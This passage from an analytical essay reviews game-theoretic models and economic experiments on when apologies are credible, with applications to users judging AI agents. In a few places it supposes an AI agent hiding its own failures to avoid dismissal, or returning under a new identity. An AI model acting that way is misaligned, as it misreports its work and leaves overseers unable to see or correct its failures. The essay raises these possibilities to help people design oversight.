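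Even so, listeners do not need to detect guilt perfectly. O'Connor points to evolutionary models in which even slightly trustworthy expressions of guilt reduce the cost an apology must have. In the earlier example, where the relationship is worth 3 to an unreliable sender and 10 to a reliable one, an apology has to cost more than 3. If listeners detect a third of false apologies, an unreliable sender can expect only 2 from apologising, so a cost just above 2 is enough. If listeners also mistakenly reject one sincere apology in ten, a reliable sender can expect 9 and will still apologise.

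This reply depends on at least a weak link between what the listener perceives and what the sender will do. A written apology from a language model comes without a facial expression or tone of voice, so any such link would have to be in the wording.

### An apology that is also a contract

In an extension of Ho's model, an apology puts the sender's relationship with the listener at stake. After a failure, the listener offers the sender a contract. If the sender apologises, the listener continues the relationship but will end it at the next failure. If the sender stays silent, the listener goes on judging it by its results. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019) use this version to explain how an apology can backfire when the same firm fails again. They state that the contract has a separating equilibrium, in which only firms with good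 intentions apologise and accept the threat.

Suppose that a reliable agent fails on 5% of its tasks and an unreliable one on 40%, that each knows its own rate, and that each wants as many tasks as possible. Let *p* be an agent's failure rate and *E* the number of tasks it can expect after apologising, up to and including its next failure. It is sure to get one task. With probability 1 − *p* it succeeds, and can then expect another *E* tasks. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*.

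Suppose also that staying silent is worth 5 tasks to either agent, perhaps because the listener gives a silent agent five more small jobs and then replaces it.

| Agent | Failure rate | Tasks expected after apologising | Tasks expected after silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 5% | 20 | 5 | Apologise |
| Unreliable | 40% | 2.5 | 5 | Stay silent |

Apologising carries no penalty in itself, but only the reliable agent does it, because an agent that has apologised loses its place the next time it fails. An agent that fails often can expect to lose its place quickly. Under these terms, agents that fail on less than a fifth of their tasks should apologise, and those that fail more often should not.

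For only the reliable agent to apologise, silence has to be worth between 2.5 and 20 tasks. If the listener dismissed silent agents at once, both agents would apologise, because even the unreliable one would get 2.5 tasks by apologising and none by staying silent. If the listener let silent agents stay until their second failure, the reliable one could expect 40 tasks from silence and the unreliable one 5, so neither would apologise. The listener therefore has to offer silent agents something that an unreliable agent would accept but a reliable one would turn down.

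The loss from that offer may exceed the value of the information. In the earlier model, the listener gains 4 per task from a reliable agent and loses 6 per task from an unreliable one, and the agent is equally likely to be either after the first failure.

| What happens | Listener's expected total |
|---|---|
| Both agents apologise, and the listener dismisses each at its next failure | ½ × 80 − ½ × 15 = 32.5 |
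| Only the reliable agent apologises, and the silent one gets five ordinary tasks | ½ × 80 − ½ × 30 = 25 |
| Only the reliable agent apologises, and the silent one gets five minor tasks that cost the listener 1 each | ½ × 80 − ½ × 5 = 37.5 |

Separating the two is worthwhile here only if the listener loses less than 15 in total on the silent agent's five tasks. Most of the benefit comes from the dismissal rule, which removes an unreliable agent after 2.5 tasks on average even if its apology meant nothing. The rule is therefore useful with a language model that apologises after every failure out of habit, because it limits the damage even though the apology does not reveal the model's type.

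So far the contract has only sorted agents whose failure rates are fixed. It acts as a commitment when an agent can choose how careful to be. Suppose the unreliable agent could cut its failure rate to 5% by checking its work, but checking would use up 30% of the value of each job. If it stays silent, it is guaranteed five jobs, and checking would leave it with 3.5 instead of 5, so it doesn't check. If it apologises, it can expect 20 jobs worth 0.7 each, or 14 in total, by checking, and only 2.5 by not checking. It will therefore apologise and check its work, even though its character is the same.

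### Seeing the next failure

The contract works only if the listener notices the next failure. An unreliable agent lasts longer when the listener misses some failures. Its expected number of tasks is 2.5 divided by the share of failures that lead to dismissal. If that share is below half, the agent can expect more than 5 tasks, so it will apologise too.

False alarms have the opposite effect. A listener who mistakes one good task in six for a failure would dismiss even the reliable agent after 4.8 tasks on average. The reliable agent would then gain less by apologising than by staying silent, so it would stop apologising.

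Many promises concern things that nobody can observe directly. Schelling's examples include an employee who agrees not to steal from inventory and a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". The two sides may have to tie the agreement to something they can measure, such as a specified loss of stock, even though stock can go missing for reasons other than theft. Similarly, a user who wants a coding agent to "be more careful" would have to name an event, such as a failed test or an unapproved deletion. The user also needs a way to learn of that event without relying on the agent's own report, because an agent that will be replaced after its next failure has a new reason to hide it.

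The agent that apologised must also still be there at the next failure. If an unreliable agent can return under a new name after every dismissal, 2.5 tasks is only the length of one stay, and it can repeat the apology over any number of stays. If the operator replaces the underlying model between the apology and the next failure, the listener may dismiss a system that made no promise and has a different failure rate.

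Finally, whoever decides whether to apologise must care about losing future work and know how often the agent fails. An agent that fails 40% of the time but believes it fails 10% of the time would expect 10 tasks and accept the contract in good faith.

### The temptation to forgive again

The listener has to carry out the dismissal, and may not want to when the time comes. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England took his army elsewhere after John Marshal handed over his son William as a hostage. John did not value the hostage enough to keep his word, and used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat, and William eventually went home.

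In the apology contract, the listener has a more ordinary reason to be reluctant to dismiss an agent that apologised and failed again. If only reliable agents apologise, that agent is still reliable. It fails on 5% of its tasks, and this was one of them. Keeping it would be worth 4 a task, so dismissing it makes sense only as a way of keeping up the threat to others.

Dismissing an agent that fails is easier to justify if some unreliable agents also apologise. The listener should still keep an agent only if the chance that it is reliable is above 60%. Suppose the listener thinks that 90% of the agents that apologise are reliable, and one of them fails on its next task. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this agent is reliable drops to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.04), or 53%, so the listener should dismiss it. If the listener had started at 95%, the chance would still be 70% after the failure, and the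 listener would want to keep the agent. A contract that is better at separating reliable agents from unreliable ones therefore gives the listener less reason to enforce it.

Schelling saw the same difficulty in threats. Once a threat has failed, both sides would prefer to forget it, and any loophole visible beforehand makes the threat less credible. A second apology gives the listener an easy loophole. In *Predictable and Predictive Emotions*, Schniter and Sheremeta (2014) observe that people known to have breached trust often use promises and apologies effectively, even with strangers.

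The listener can forgive some failures without giving the unreliable agent a reason to apologise. If the listener notices every failure and forgives 40% of them at random, the unreliable agent can expect 2.5 / 0.6, or about 4.2 tasks, which is still less than it can expect from staying silent. The reliable agent can expect about 33 tasks instead of 20, so the listener keeps good agents for longer. If the listener forgives more than half, the unreliable agent will apologise as well. Failures the listener misses add to those it forgives. A listener who notices 70% of failures and forgives 30% of those dismisses the agent after only 49% of failures, which is just too few to deter the unreliable agent from apologising.

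Announcing the penalty in advance may help the listener impose it. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which people punished more often, at their own expense, when they could send threats beforehand. The threats also deterred others from exploiting them. The paper explains this by anger that depends on what people expected, which fits Hirshleifer's view of emotion as a guarantee.

A listener who does not trust their own resolve to carry out a threat can hand over the decision. Schelling suggests giving it to someone whose pay or reputation depends on carrying out the threat. He also mentions a Yale rule that protected instructors from pressure by preventing them from changing recorded grades. The user of an AI agent could have software withdraw the agent's access after the next failed test, provided the user cannot simply restore it.

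Schelling's other remedy is to divide one large penalty into smaller ones. A donor country's threat to end all aid may not be believable, because carrying it out would hurt both sides too much, but the donor can cut aid a little after each misuse of funds. A user could likewise take away part of an agent's work after each failure instead of dismissing the agent. In the example, each cut has to remove more than half of the agent's remaining work. If it removed exactly half, the unreliable agent could expect 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + ... = 5 tasks, the same as it would get by staying silent.

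## When does apologising work in repeated games with mistakes?

Dismissing a partner at the next failure is a harsh rule when both sides mean well, because each will eventually make a mistake. Game theorists have studied gentler rules, mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with noise. When two players use tit-for-tat, a single mistake starts a cycle of retaliation. An apology is one way to end it, but players can also end it without communicating.

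### Making amends by conduct

The economist Robert Sugden described a wordless solution, *contrite tit for tat*, in 1986, and the anthropologist Robert Boyd analysed it in 1989. Each player starts in good standing, loses it by defecting against a partner in good standing, and regains it by cooperating. Defecting against a partner in bad standing counts as fair retaliation and doesn't harm the retaliator's standing. A contrite player defects only when its own standing is good and its partner's is bad, so after defecting by mistake, it cooperates while its partner retaliates for one round.

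| Round | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperates, to make amends | Defects, in retaliation | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 | 2 |

After 20 rounds each player has 39 points. Each loses 1 point because of the slip, whereas under tit for tat one loses 8 and the other 11.

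A cheat gains nothing from this arrangement. If it defects and then makes amends, it gets 3 in the first round and 0 in the second, less than the 4 it would have got by cooperating in both. If it defects again instead of making amends, B keeps defecting too, and the cheat gets 1 a round. A player can't apologise without cooperating, because cooperating is how it apologises.

The players do have to agree on who is in bad standing. In *The logic of contrition*, Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) found that contrite tit for tat is as good as tit for tat at invading a population of defectors, and recovers from slips much better when both players use it. But they found it vulnerable to errors of perception. Suppose A cooperates in round 2 and B mistakenly sees a defection. B retaliates in round 3. A knows of no offence, so it takes this for an unprovoked attack and retaliates in round 4. B thought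 the matter was settled, so it sees A's retaliation as unprovoked too. They keep taking turns retaliating, as two tit-for-tat players would, and neither makes amends because each believes the other started it. Talking could help if B said what it had seen. A is unlikely to apologise first, since it does not know it has anything to apologise for.

Another wordless remedy is generosity, which means sometimes cooperating after a defection. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generous and contrite versions of tit for tat. The generous version was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise, but the contrite version restored cooperation even faster among players who had. This makes sense because a contrite player can end a feud that its own mistake started, but not one started by the mistake of an ordinary tit-for-tat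 partner, who makes no amends. Generosity can end both kinds of feud, but it also lets some deliberate defections go unpunished.

### How far forgiveness gets on its own

An apology is useful only if it achieves more than plain forgiveness would. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues, 2013) provides a baseline. In its game, players take turns, and a player can give up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gains more. The Forgiver strategy responds to a defection by defecting once, then tries cooperating again, whatever the partner has done in the meantime. It competed with 25 other simple strategies, including tit for tat and *grim trigger*, which cooperates at first but defects for the rest of the game once the partner defects.

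When the benefit was 3, 5% of moves were mistakes and each player made 100 moves, two Forgivers scored about 175 points each out of a possible 200, while two tit-for-tat players scored about 105 each. Zagorsky and colleagues then started 10,000 populations with random mixtures of the strategies and let the successful ones spread. 77% of the populations settled into a cooperative mixture in which 83% of players were Forgivers. Grim trigger took over in 18% and pure defection in 5%.

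With a benefit of 2, cooperation led by Forgiver emerged in only 33% of cases. Unconditional forgiveness does badly against exploiters. In the game with a benefit of 3, a pure defector gained 148 points against a Forgiver, who lost 36. By the paper's formula for endless games, pure defectors cannot invade a population of Forgivers at this error rate if the benefit is more than about 2.3 times the cost. Apologies have most to offer below that level, where forgiving everyone leaves players open to exploitation and they need a way to forgive only the right partners.

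### What a fake apology has to cost

Rosenstock and O'Connor add apologies to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each player follows one of five strategies.

| Strategy | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | Always cooperates |
| Defector | Always defects |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the partner defects, then always defects |
| Guilt-prone | Plays grim trigger, but apologises when it defects and goes back to cooperating with a partner who apologises |
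| Faker | Always defects and always apologises |

In the main results, every player does the opposite of what it intended 1% of the time, and the chance of another round, *n*, is 0.95, so a game lasts 20 rounds on average. A guilt-prone player's apology always convinces a guilt-prone partner. A faker's apology convinces with probability *p*, and a single unconvincing one ends the partner's trust for the rest of the game. Frank's idea that guilt is hard to fake corresponds to a *p* below 1, since at 1 anyone could fake it perfectly.

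Apologies help in this game even though mistakes are rare. Two grim-trigger players average about 35 points, because the first mistake by either one ends their cooperation. Two guilt-prone players average 39.7 points, even if 0.4 points are deducted for each apology.

In the simplest case, listeners believe every apology and nobody makes mistakes. A faker who loses *x* with each apology then gets 3 − *x* in every round against a guilt-prone partner, while two guilt-prone players each get 2. Faking does worse only if *x* is more than 1, the amount a player gains by defecting instead of cooperating.

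The required cost drops sharply if listeners sometimes see through a fake. A faker gets 1 − *x* in every round, plus an extra 2 in each round in which its partner still trusts it. The game lasts 1/(1 − *n*) rounds on average, and the partner's trust lasts 1/(1 − *pn*). Comparing the faker's total with the 2/(1 − *n*) that an honest player gets, faking fails if

*x* > 2(1 − *n*)/(1 − *pn*) − 1

The table gives this minimum cost for games of different average lengths. Slips at a rate of 1% hardly change the figures.

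| Chance that a fake apology convinces | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

If a faker has a 5% chance of being detected after every round, the probability that 20 fake apologies in a row all go undetected is only 36%.

These minimums show when a few fakers cannot invade a population that is already guilt-prone. Rosenstock and O'Connor used simulations to answer the harder question of whether guilt-prone behaviour would take hold in a mixed population. For each setting, they started 10,000 populations with random proportions of cooperators, defectors, guilt-prone players and fakers. Strategies that earned more than average became more common, until nearly everyone was guilt-prone or nearly everyone defected. When fakers succeeded 95% of the time, the guilt-prone strategy won most often with a cost of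 0.4. When they succeeded 90% of the time, the best cost was 0.2. When they succeeded less often than that, any cost made the guilt-prone strategy less likely to win.

In the formulas in Rosenstock and O'Connor's appendix, a guilt-prone player incurs the cost of apologising after every defection, including those it makes in retaliation. Against a pure defector it therefore incurs the cost in almost every round, and at a cost of 0.4 it loses about 7.6 points a game. Honest players slip in only 1% of rounds, so apologising for slips sets each of them back by just 0.08 points a game at the same cost. The best costs of 0.4 and 0.2 depend on players apologising for retaliation. If they apologised only for slips, they could bear a higher cost, and the best cost would probably be higher too.

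After fakers drive out the guilt-prone players, plain defectors drive out the fakers, because apologising lowers the fakers' payoff. Abuse of apologies therefore ends with nobody apologising. If fake apologies didn't lower payoffs, fakers would do as well as defectors in a population of defectors, and empty apologies could persist indefinitely.

It helps if players lose more payoff by faking an apology than by apologising honestly, perhaps because listeners demand more from someone who seems insincere. (Rosenstock and O'Connor's paper writes this inequality the wrong way round in one place, but in its explanation and simulations fakers lose at least as much.) With fakers succeeding 95% of the time, Rosenstock and O'Connor set the honest player's loss at 0 and then at 0.2, and raised the faker's loss to as much as 0.9. In both cases, guilt-proneness became more likely to evolve as the faker's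 loss grew. It was generally less likely to evolve when honest players also lost payoff by apologising. This is the same pattern as with the sparrow's bib.

Adding grim triggers to the population helps guilt-prone players when apologising lowers a player's payoff only slightly, because grim triggers disproportionately harm defectors and fakers. When apologising lowers the payoff a lot, grim triggers do so well that they crowd out the guilt-prone players.

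### Paying the victim

In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, the cost of an apology benefits nobody. In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013), the player who apologises compensates the victim. That model built on earlier ones, including Okamoto and Matsumura's (2000) model of punishment and apology. According to Han and colleagues, an apology in those earlier models works only if it costs enough.

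In the main example, a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the partner 2, so two cooperators get 1 each per round and two defectors get 0. Suppose one player defects against a cooperator and then pays compensation.

| Compensation | Faker's payoff per round | Victim's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the compensation is above 1, the faker does worse than an honest cooperator, and the victim does better than if neither player had cooperated. The threshold again equals the gain from defecting, since the faker saved 1 by not cooperating. Compensation also hurts honest players less than a loss that benefits no one. Two partners who defect by mistake equally often receive on average as much compensation as they give, so even a large amount doesn't leave them worse off.

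Compensation deters fakers, but a player can also defect and refuse to pay. Han and colleagues therefore compared two versions of their apologising strategy. In one, the apologiser proposes an agreement before the first round, and setting it up costs 1. Under the agreement, anyone who defects owes the other player 2, and refusing to pay ends the relationship and incurs a penalty of 2.5. The other version has no agreement and no penalty for refusing to pay. The simulated population had 100 players, who tended to copy more successful ones. Games averaged 10 rounds, and players made mistakes 5% of the time. The table shows the share of time that the whole population used each strategy.

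| Strategy | With an agreement | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, and pays after a slip | 75% | 23% |
| Defects and never pays, but accepts payment | 6% | 48% |
| Defects and pays each time (a faker) | 5% | 8% |
| Always defects and rejects any agreement | 10% | 18% |
| Others | 4% | 2% |

Without an agreement, players who don't pay do far more damage than fakers. Han and colleagues calculate that apologisers could compete with non-payers only if the benefit of cooperation were more than six times its cost. At that ratio, tit for tat already sustains cooperation, so apologies are hardly needed.

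The agreement also changes how large the payment that comes with an apology should be. In this example, apologisers need a payment of about 1.08 to have the advantage over fakers, once the cost of the agreement is included. The best payment is much higher with an agreement than without one, and it keeps rising as cooperation becomes more valuable instead of levelling off. Han and colleagues summarise this as "commitments bring about sincerity". A higher payment exposes fakers but also increases the temptation to refuse to pay, so a population can sustain it only if refusal has a penalty.

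Han and colleagues then added tit for tat, its generous version and a strategy that changes its move after a poor result. Apologisers with agreements did best at every error rate, up to 20% of moves. When the researchers removed these apologisers, defectors took over.

### When a cheap apology is worse than none

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) tested whether the penalty for breaking an agreement makes apologies unnecessary, by letting players choose what to do after a breach. Cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner 2, setting up the agreement cost 0.25, and breaking it cost 4. In the version without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, cooperated while they lasted, and defected for the rest of the game after a breach. This revenge raised the overall level of cooperation, but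 it also meant that a mistake could end a good partnership.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player who had defected save the agreement by paying compensation. The results depended on how the payment compared with the cost of cooperating.

When the payment was at least 1, players who cooperated, apologised after slips and forgave others did better than those who took revenge. They did best with payments between 1 and 4. At an error rate of 10%, they did better than the vengeful players until the payment reached about 7. Above that, revenge was again the better strategy.

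When the payment was below 1, fakers took over. They entered agreements, defected in every round and paid the small fee each time. Players cooperated less than they did with revenge alone at the same error rate. They would have been better off if nobody had been able to apologise, because the cheap apology let fakers defect without breaching the agreement.

A free apology was equivalent to forgiveness without an apology. Forgiving players gained from it only if the benefit of cooperation was large enough compared with what the cooperator gave up, which is also when Forgiver did well. Someone who forgives an AI agent whenever it says sorry can usefully compare that policy with forgiving it whenever it fails.

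In a further test, players differed in how much they offered as an apology and in the minimum they would accept. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly. Two such players could never make peace, because each would reject the other's apology.

### Guilt that depends on the partner's guilt

Guilt can also lower a player's payoff without giving the victim anything. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* (Pereira, Han and Lopes, 2021) reviews a family of models in which each player counts its own wrongs. When the count reaches the player's threshold, the player loses some of its payoff to bring the count down and may change its behaviour. A player with a threshold of zero feels guilty after its first defection, and one with an infinite threshold never does.

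Such guilt survives only if it responds to the partner. Suppose a player defects in the first round, feels guilty and cooperates from then on, whatever its partner feels. A partner without guilt will keep defecting and get, say, 3 points in every later round, while the guilty player gets 0. Now suppose the player feels guilty only if its partner does too. Against a partner without guilt, it keeps defecting and gets 1 point a round. With a partner like itself, both cooperate after the first round and get 2 points each in every later round. Pereira and colleagues found that players without guilt easily dominate those who feel guilty whatever their partner feels, but that cooperation thrives if guilt is mutual.

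Indiscriminate guilt takes less effort than guilt that depends on what a partner feels. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) tested whether it could survive when players interact only with their neighbours. They compared populations in which everyone meets everyone with grids and with networks in which a few players have very many links. On both the grids and the networks, guilt-prone strategies dominated over a wider range of costs, and cooperation was higher. Even indiscriminate guilt could survive there, because guilt-prone players formed clusters that shielded them from exploiters.

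This is limited evidence about apologies after mistakes, for two reasons. First, Cimpeanu and colleagues left noise out of their model, so the guilty player's first defection is deliberate. Second, none of their six strategies displays guilt without also losing payoff. A player that could display guilt without that loss and keep defecting would get a payoff of 3 a round from the players who stop defecting when they see guilt in a partner.

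### Occasional cheats and new partners

The players in all these models follow fixed rules. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, a guilt-prone player never defects on purpose and a faker always does. An opportunist could cooperate most of the time, occasionally defect on purpose, and apologise as if it had made a mistake. If its apology is as convincing as an honest one and lowers its payoff by 0.4, each deliberate defection earns it 2.6 instead of the 2 it would get by cooperating. However long the game, apologising would have to lower the payoff by more than 1 to remove the temptation. Contrite tit for tat does not have this weakness, because a player gains only 1 by defecting and gives up 2 to make amends.

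Listeners could also protect themselves by counting apologies. A partner who makes a mistake in 1% of rounds should need to apologise about once every 100 rounds, so five apologies in 20 rounds would be very unlikely to result from bad luck. The guilt-prone player doesn't keep count, and neither does a user who judges each of an agent's apologies separately.

The models also assume that partners keep meeting. In a 20-round game with fakes that convince 95% of the time, a cost of 0.03 deters fakers only because a faker has to stay with the partner who has detected the fake. If the faker could leave at once and find another guilt-prone partner who knew nothing of its past, it would get 3 − *x* in every round, and the apology would again have to cost more than 1. A software agent with thousands of users is in a similar position unless the users share what they learn. The penalty of 2.5 in Han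 and colleagues' agreement suits this problem better, because a player who defects and leaves still owes it.

Finally, the models link apologising and forgiving by assumption. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues assume that a player forgives if and only if it receives an apology. Rosenstock and O'Connor's guilt-prone strategy combines the two behaviours, and they acknowledge that they have not explained how the combination arose. It is easier to explain why it would last. In a population where everyone does both, a player who stopped apologising would lose partners after its own mistakes, and one who stopped forgiving would give up good partners after theirs. It is harder to explain how the combination would start, because apologising doesn't help if nobody forgives, and being willing to accept apologies doesn't help if nobody makes them.

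Rosenstock and O'Connor compare the combination to what biologists call a green beard, a visible trait that altruists use to recognise one another but that is otherwise unrelated to altruism. Anyone who has the trait without being an altruist threatens the arrangement. If people learned to forgive among speakers who usually gave something up by apologising, a language model can prompt the same forgiveness without giving anything up.

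## Do people believe bare apologies, and are they right to?

The models of repeated games build forgiveness into the listener's strategy. Real listeners can refuse to forgive, and by Ho's reasoning they often should, because both reliable and unreliable speakers can make a bare apology. Much of the psychological research asks people to imagine or remember an offence, which may exaggerate what an apology achieves. Scientific American's *Apologies Fail to Live Up to Our Expectations* describes research by De Cremer, whose team staged betrayals of trust over €10 and found that people overestimate how much an apology will help them. Experiments in which people actually lose money to each other are better evidence.

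### Was it a mistake?

In *On the Acceptance of Apologies*, Fischbacher and Utikal (2010) turned the prisoner's dilemma into a quiz, so that a defection could be an honest mistake. Their 356 participants played in pairs, and each player started a round with 60 points, worth one cent each. Player A answered a multiple-choice question, such as which of four cities is the capital of Japan. A correct answer took 40 points from A and gave B 120, and a wrong answer changed nothing. B then answered a question, and a correct answer took 40 points from B and gave A 120. B could keep the 40 points by answering wrong on purpose, and A couldn't be sure whether B had done this or didn't know the answer.

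B could then write A a message, and A could destroy some of B's points, giving up one point for every five destroyed. Everyone played ten rounds, each with a new partner, so an apology could help B avoid punishment but not win back a partner.

Fischbacher and Utikal define an apology as admitting blame and expressing regret. By that definition, 41% of B players apologised when A had answered correctly and B had not. Few players said outright that they had not meant to do it, and more often they wrote that they had thought the answer was something else. In a separate version of the game, B could not send messages.

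| What B did after a wrong answer | A players who punished B |
|---|---|
| Apologised | 48% |
| Could not send a message | 52% |
| Could have sent a message but stayed silent | 65% |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, so apologising did not clearly reduce punishment below what B would have faced with no way to write. Staying silent when B could have written increased it. Victims seem to have expected an apology and held its absence against B. Once A had decided to punish, an apology made no difference to how many points A destroyed.

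Fischbacher and Utikal conclude that people apologised mainly from fear of punishment, because the apology rate fell from 41% to 9% in a version where A could not punish. Their other figures suggest a kinder explanation, that people mostly apologised for honest mistakes, which made up a smaller share of wrong answers in that version. Participants who had nothing to gain from a wrong answer got about 85% of the questions right. When A could punish, B players answered 68% correctly, which implies that about 80% of them were trying to answer correctly. Of the 32 wrong answers in every 100, about 12 were honest and 20 deliberate. When A could not punish, B players answered only 42% correctly, so about half of them were trying, and only about 7 of the 58 wrong answers in every 100 were honest.

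By this estimate, honest mistakes made up 38% of the offences with punishment and 13% without it. The apology rates were similar, at 41% and 9%. Apologies may have been rarer without punishment largely because fewer people had an honest mistake to apologise for.

This does not prove that the honest players were the ones apologising. A version without the quiz, in which B simply chose whether to give A the points, gives some idea of how often people apologise for deliberate harm. The percentages imply that about 7 of the 44 offenders in that version apologised, or 16%. In the quiz version, there were 41 apologies for every 100 offences. If deliberate offenders had apologised at the 16% rate, they would have written 10 of those, and three-quarters of the apologies would have been honest. The true share is probably lower, since the quiz gave deliberate offenders a believable excuse. If honest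 and deliberate offenders had apologised equally often, only 38% of apologies would have been honest, and an apology would not have helped A judge whether B was honest. Nobody could observe which B players had known the answer, so the experiment cannot show whether victims could tell honest apologies from fake ones.

When the harm was plainly deliberate, apologising seemed to backfire. Player A punished 71% of those who apologised (about 5 out of 7) and 57% of those who stayed silent (about 13 out of 23). This is very thin evidence, but it agrees with an earlier bargaining experiment that Fischbacher and Utikal cite, in which people accepted unfair offers less often when an apology came with them.

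In *Moral licensing, instrumental apology and insincerity aversion*, Khalil and Feltovich (2018) examined a subtler reason for suspicion, that the speaker may have planned the apology before doing the harm. They analysed the choices of 318 participants in the ultimatum game, where a proposer offers to split $10 and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In one version, proposers knew before making the offer that they could add the words "Sorry for the proposal". In another, they learned this only afterwards. A third version had no apologies. Responders knew which version they were in, and after deciding on the offer they got an unexpected chance to give the proposer a bonus of up to $5 at no cost to themselves.

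The apology had no significant effect on whether responders accepted an offer. It affected the bonus only when proposers had known about the apology in advance, in which case responders gave smaller bonuses to proposers who apologised than to those who made the same offer without apologising. Khalil and Feltovich call this "insincerity aversion" and describe it as punishment.

The regressions suggest instead that responders rewarded proposers for not apologising more than they punished insincere apologies. Proposers who apologised got about the same bonus as those in the version without apologies, while those who knew they could apologise and did not got more. Offers of $3 show the pattern, although the samples are very small. The average bonus was $4.20 for the five proposers who had passed up a known chance to apologise, $2.11 for the nine who had apologised, and $1.22 where no apology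 was possible.

They also had little reason to be more suspicious of proposers who knew about the apology in advance. Those proposers offered $4.02 on average, and those who found out afterwards offered $4.07.

### When someone else pays for the forgiveness

Between November 2007 and April 2008, a large seller on eBay's German site tried to persuade 632 customers to withdraw a neutral or negative rating. For an experiment reported in *The Power of Apology* (Abeler, Calaki and colleagues, 2009), the seller sent each customer one of three emails, chosen at random. The first apologised and gave a reason for the bad service, such as a manufacturer delivering the wrong goods. The second offered €2.50 and the third €5, which was a substantial refund because the average purchase was €23.20.

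| Email | Customers who withdrew their rating |
|---|---|
| Apology | 44.8% |
| €2.50 | 19.3% |
| €5 | 22.9% |

Customers who had paid more for their goods were less likely to accept the money, but the price did not significantly affect how they responded to the apology.

The apologetic email also gave an explanation and spoke of solving the problem together, while the others offered a payment and asked for bank details. No customer was asked to withdraw the rating without either an apology or a payment, so the experiment cannot show how much the apology added. Halperin and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with a coupon working better than words, among 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. Perhaps customers see a coupon after a late ride as compensation but a payment for withdrawing a rating as a bribe.

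Abeler and colleagues measured whether customers forgave the seller. They did not check whether its later deliveries arrived on time, so the study does not show whether the seller deserved forgiveness. The seller had a motive to apologise whatever it intended, because an account with less than 98% positive ratings lost its "PowerSeller" status. An employee sent the emails as part of the job and did not need to feel regret.

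The customers who accepted the apology also risked very little. They had already received bad service, and withdrawing the rating took only a few clicks. The risk fell on future buyers, who no longer saw the warning. By the time Abeler and colleagues published their results, eBay had stopped letting buyers and sellers withdraw ratings by agreement.

### Do people who apologise go on to repay?

Researchers must observe what a speaker does after apologizing to find out whether the apology deserves belief. Schniter and Sheremeta (2012) did this in *Building and Rebuilding Trust with Promises and Apologies*, using two consecutive trust games. In each of 229 pairs, an investor could keep $5, leaving the trustee with nothing, or invest it, giving the trustee $20 and the choice of how much to send back. Before the investor chose, the trustee made a nonbinding promise to return a particular amount.

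About 95% of trustees promised a profit, and 83% of investors trusted their partner. Of the trustees who received an investment, 18.8% (about 36 people) broke their promise. The researchers then announced a second game with the same partners, said it would be the last, and let trustees write a message first. In these messages, promise-breakers apologised and promised more money than before.

Suppose a trustee who has broken a promise now offers to return $10, and will pay either all of it or nothing. The investor should invest only if the chance of payment is above one half, because not investing guarantees $5. A selfish trustee would pay nothing, because there is no third game.

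Investments were profitable on average in both games. The large majority of trustees in this average had kept their first promise, so it does not show that those who apologised for breaking one went on to pay. The apology's effect is also hard to isolate because a new promise always came with it. Fischbacher and Utikal mention another trust experiment in which an apology did not restore trust without a promise.

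The participants had also rated their emotions between the two games. Schniter and Sheremeta found that trustees who reported more guilt and shame were more likely to apologise, so the apologies reflected to some extent what people felt. Messages also influenced investors. Investors' emotions, the trustee's record and the new promise together explained about 20% of the variation in whether investors trusted again, and adding whether the trustee had sent a message raised this to 29%.

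The trustees' feelings were much less useful for predicting repayment. They were related to how trustees behaved in the second game mainly among those who had kept their first promise, and hardly at all among those who had broken it. This result is tentative because the paper labels the two groups inconsistently, and a sample of about 36 promise-breakers could reveal only a strong relationship. But it suggests that an apology can be sincere without being good evidence that the person will follow through.

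A longer game gives players a selfish reason to be honest. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, studied a repeated game with noise, in which players could tell each other which move they had intended. Such a message can contain the factual part of an apology for a slip ("I meant to cooperate") without the regret. Most messages were honest, although most participants lied at least occasionally.

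These messages increased cooperation when it was very profitable but reduced it when it was less profitable. Arechar and colleagues conclude that cheap talk helps only where people already have a selfish reason to cooperate. A listener who forgives every partner claiming to have meant well will therefore do better in games where cooperation is very profitable, even though the claims sound the same in both kinds of game.

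### Why free words work among people

Many people dislike lying even when nobody will find out, which economists call *lying aversion*. Such people are more reluctant to apologise falsely than honestly, so Ho's result that bare apologies reveal nothing need not hold. Fischbacher and Utikal included both lying aversion and a dislike of being lied to in a model of their quiz. The model still allows a pooling equilibrium, in which everyone makes the same choice about apologising and the choice reveals nothing. But in any equilibrium where apologising reduces punishment, the people who apologise care at least as much about others, on average, as those who don't.

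Whether lying aversion is strong enough to make a bare apology credible depends on what a liar could gain. Suppose that 90% of reliable speakers apologise after a failure. Unreliable speakers would be lying if they apologised, and the discomfort of lying is equivalent to a loss that varies evenly between 0 and 10 across these speakers. Each apologises if forgiveness is worth more to them than their loss.

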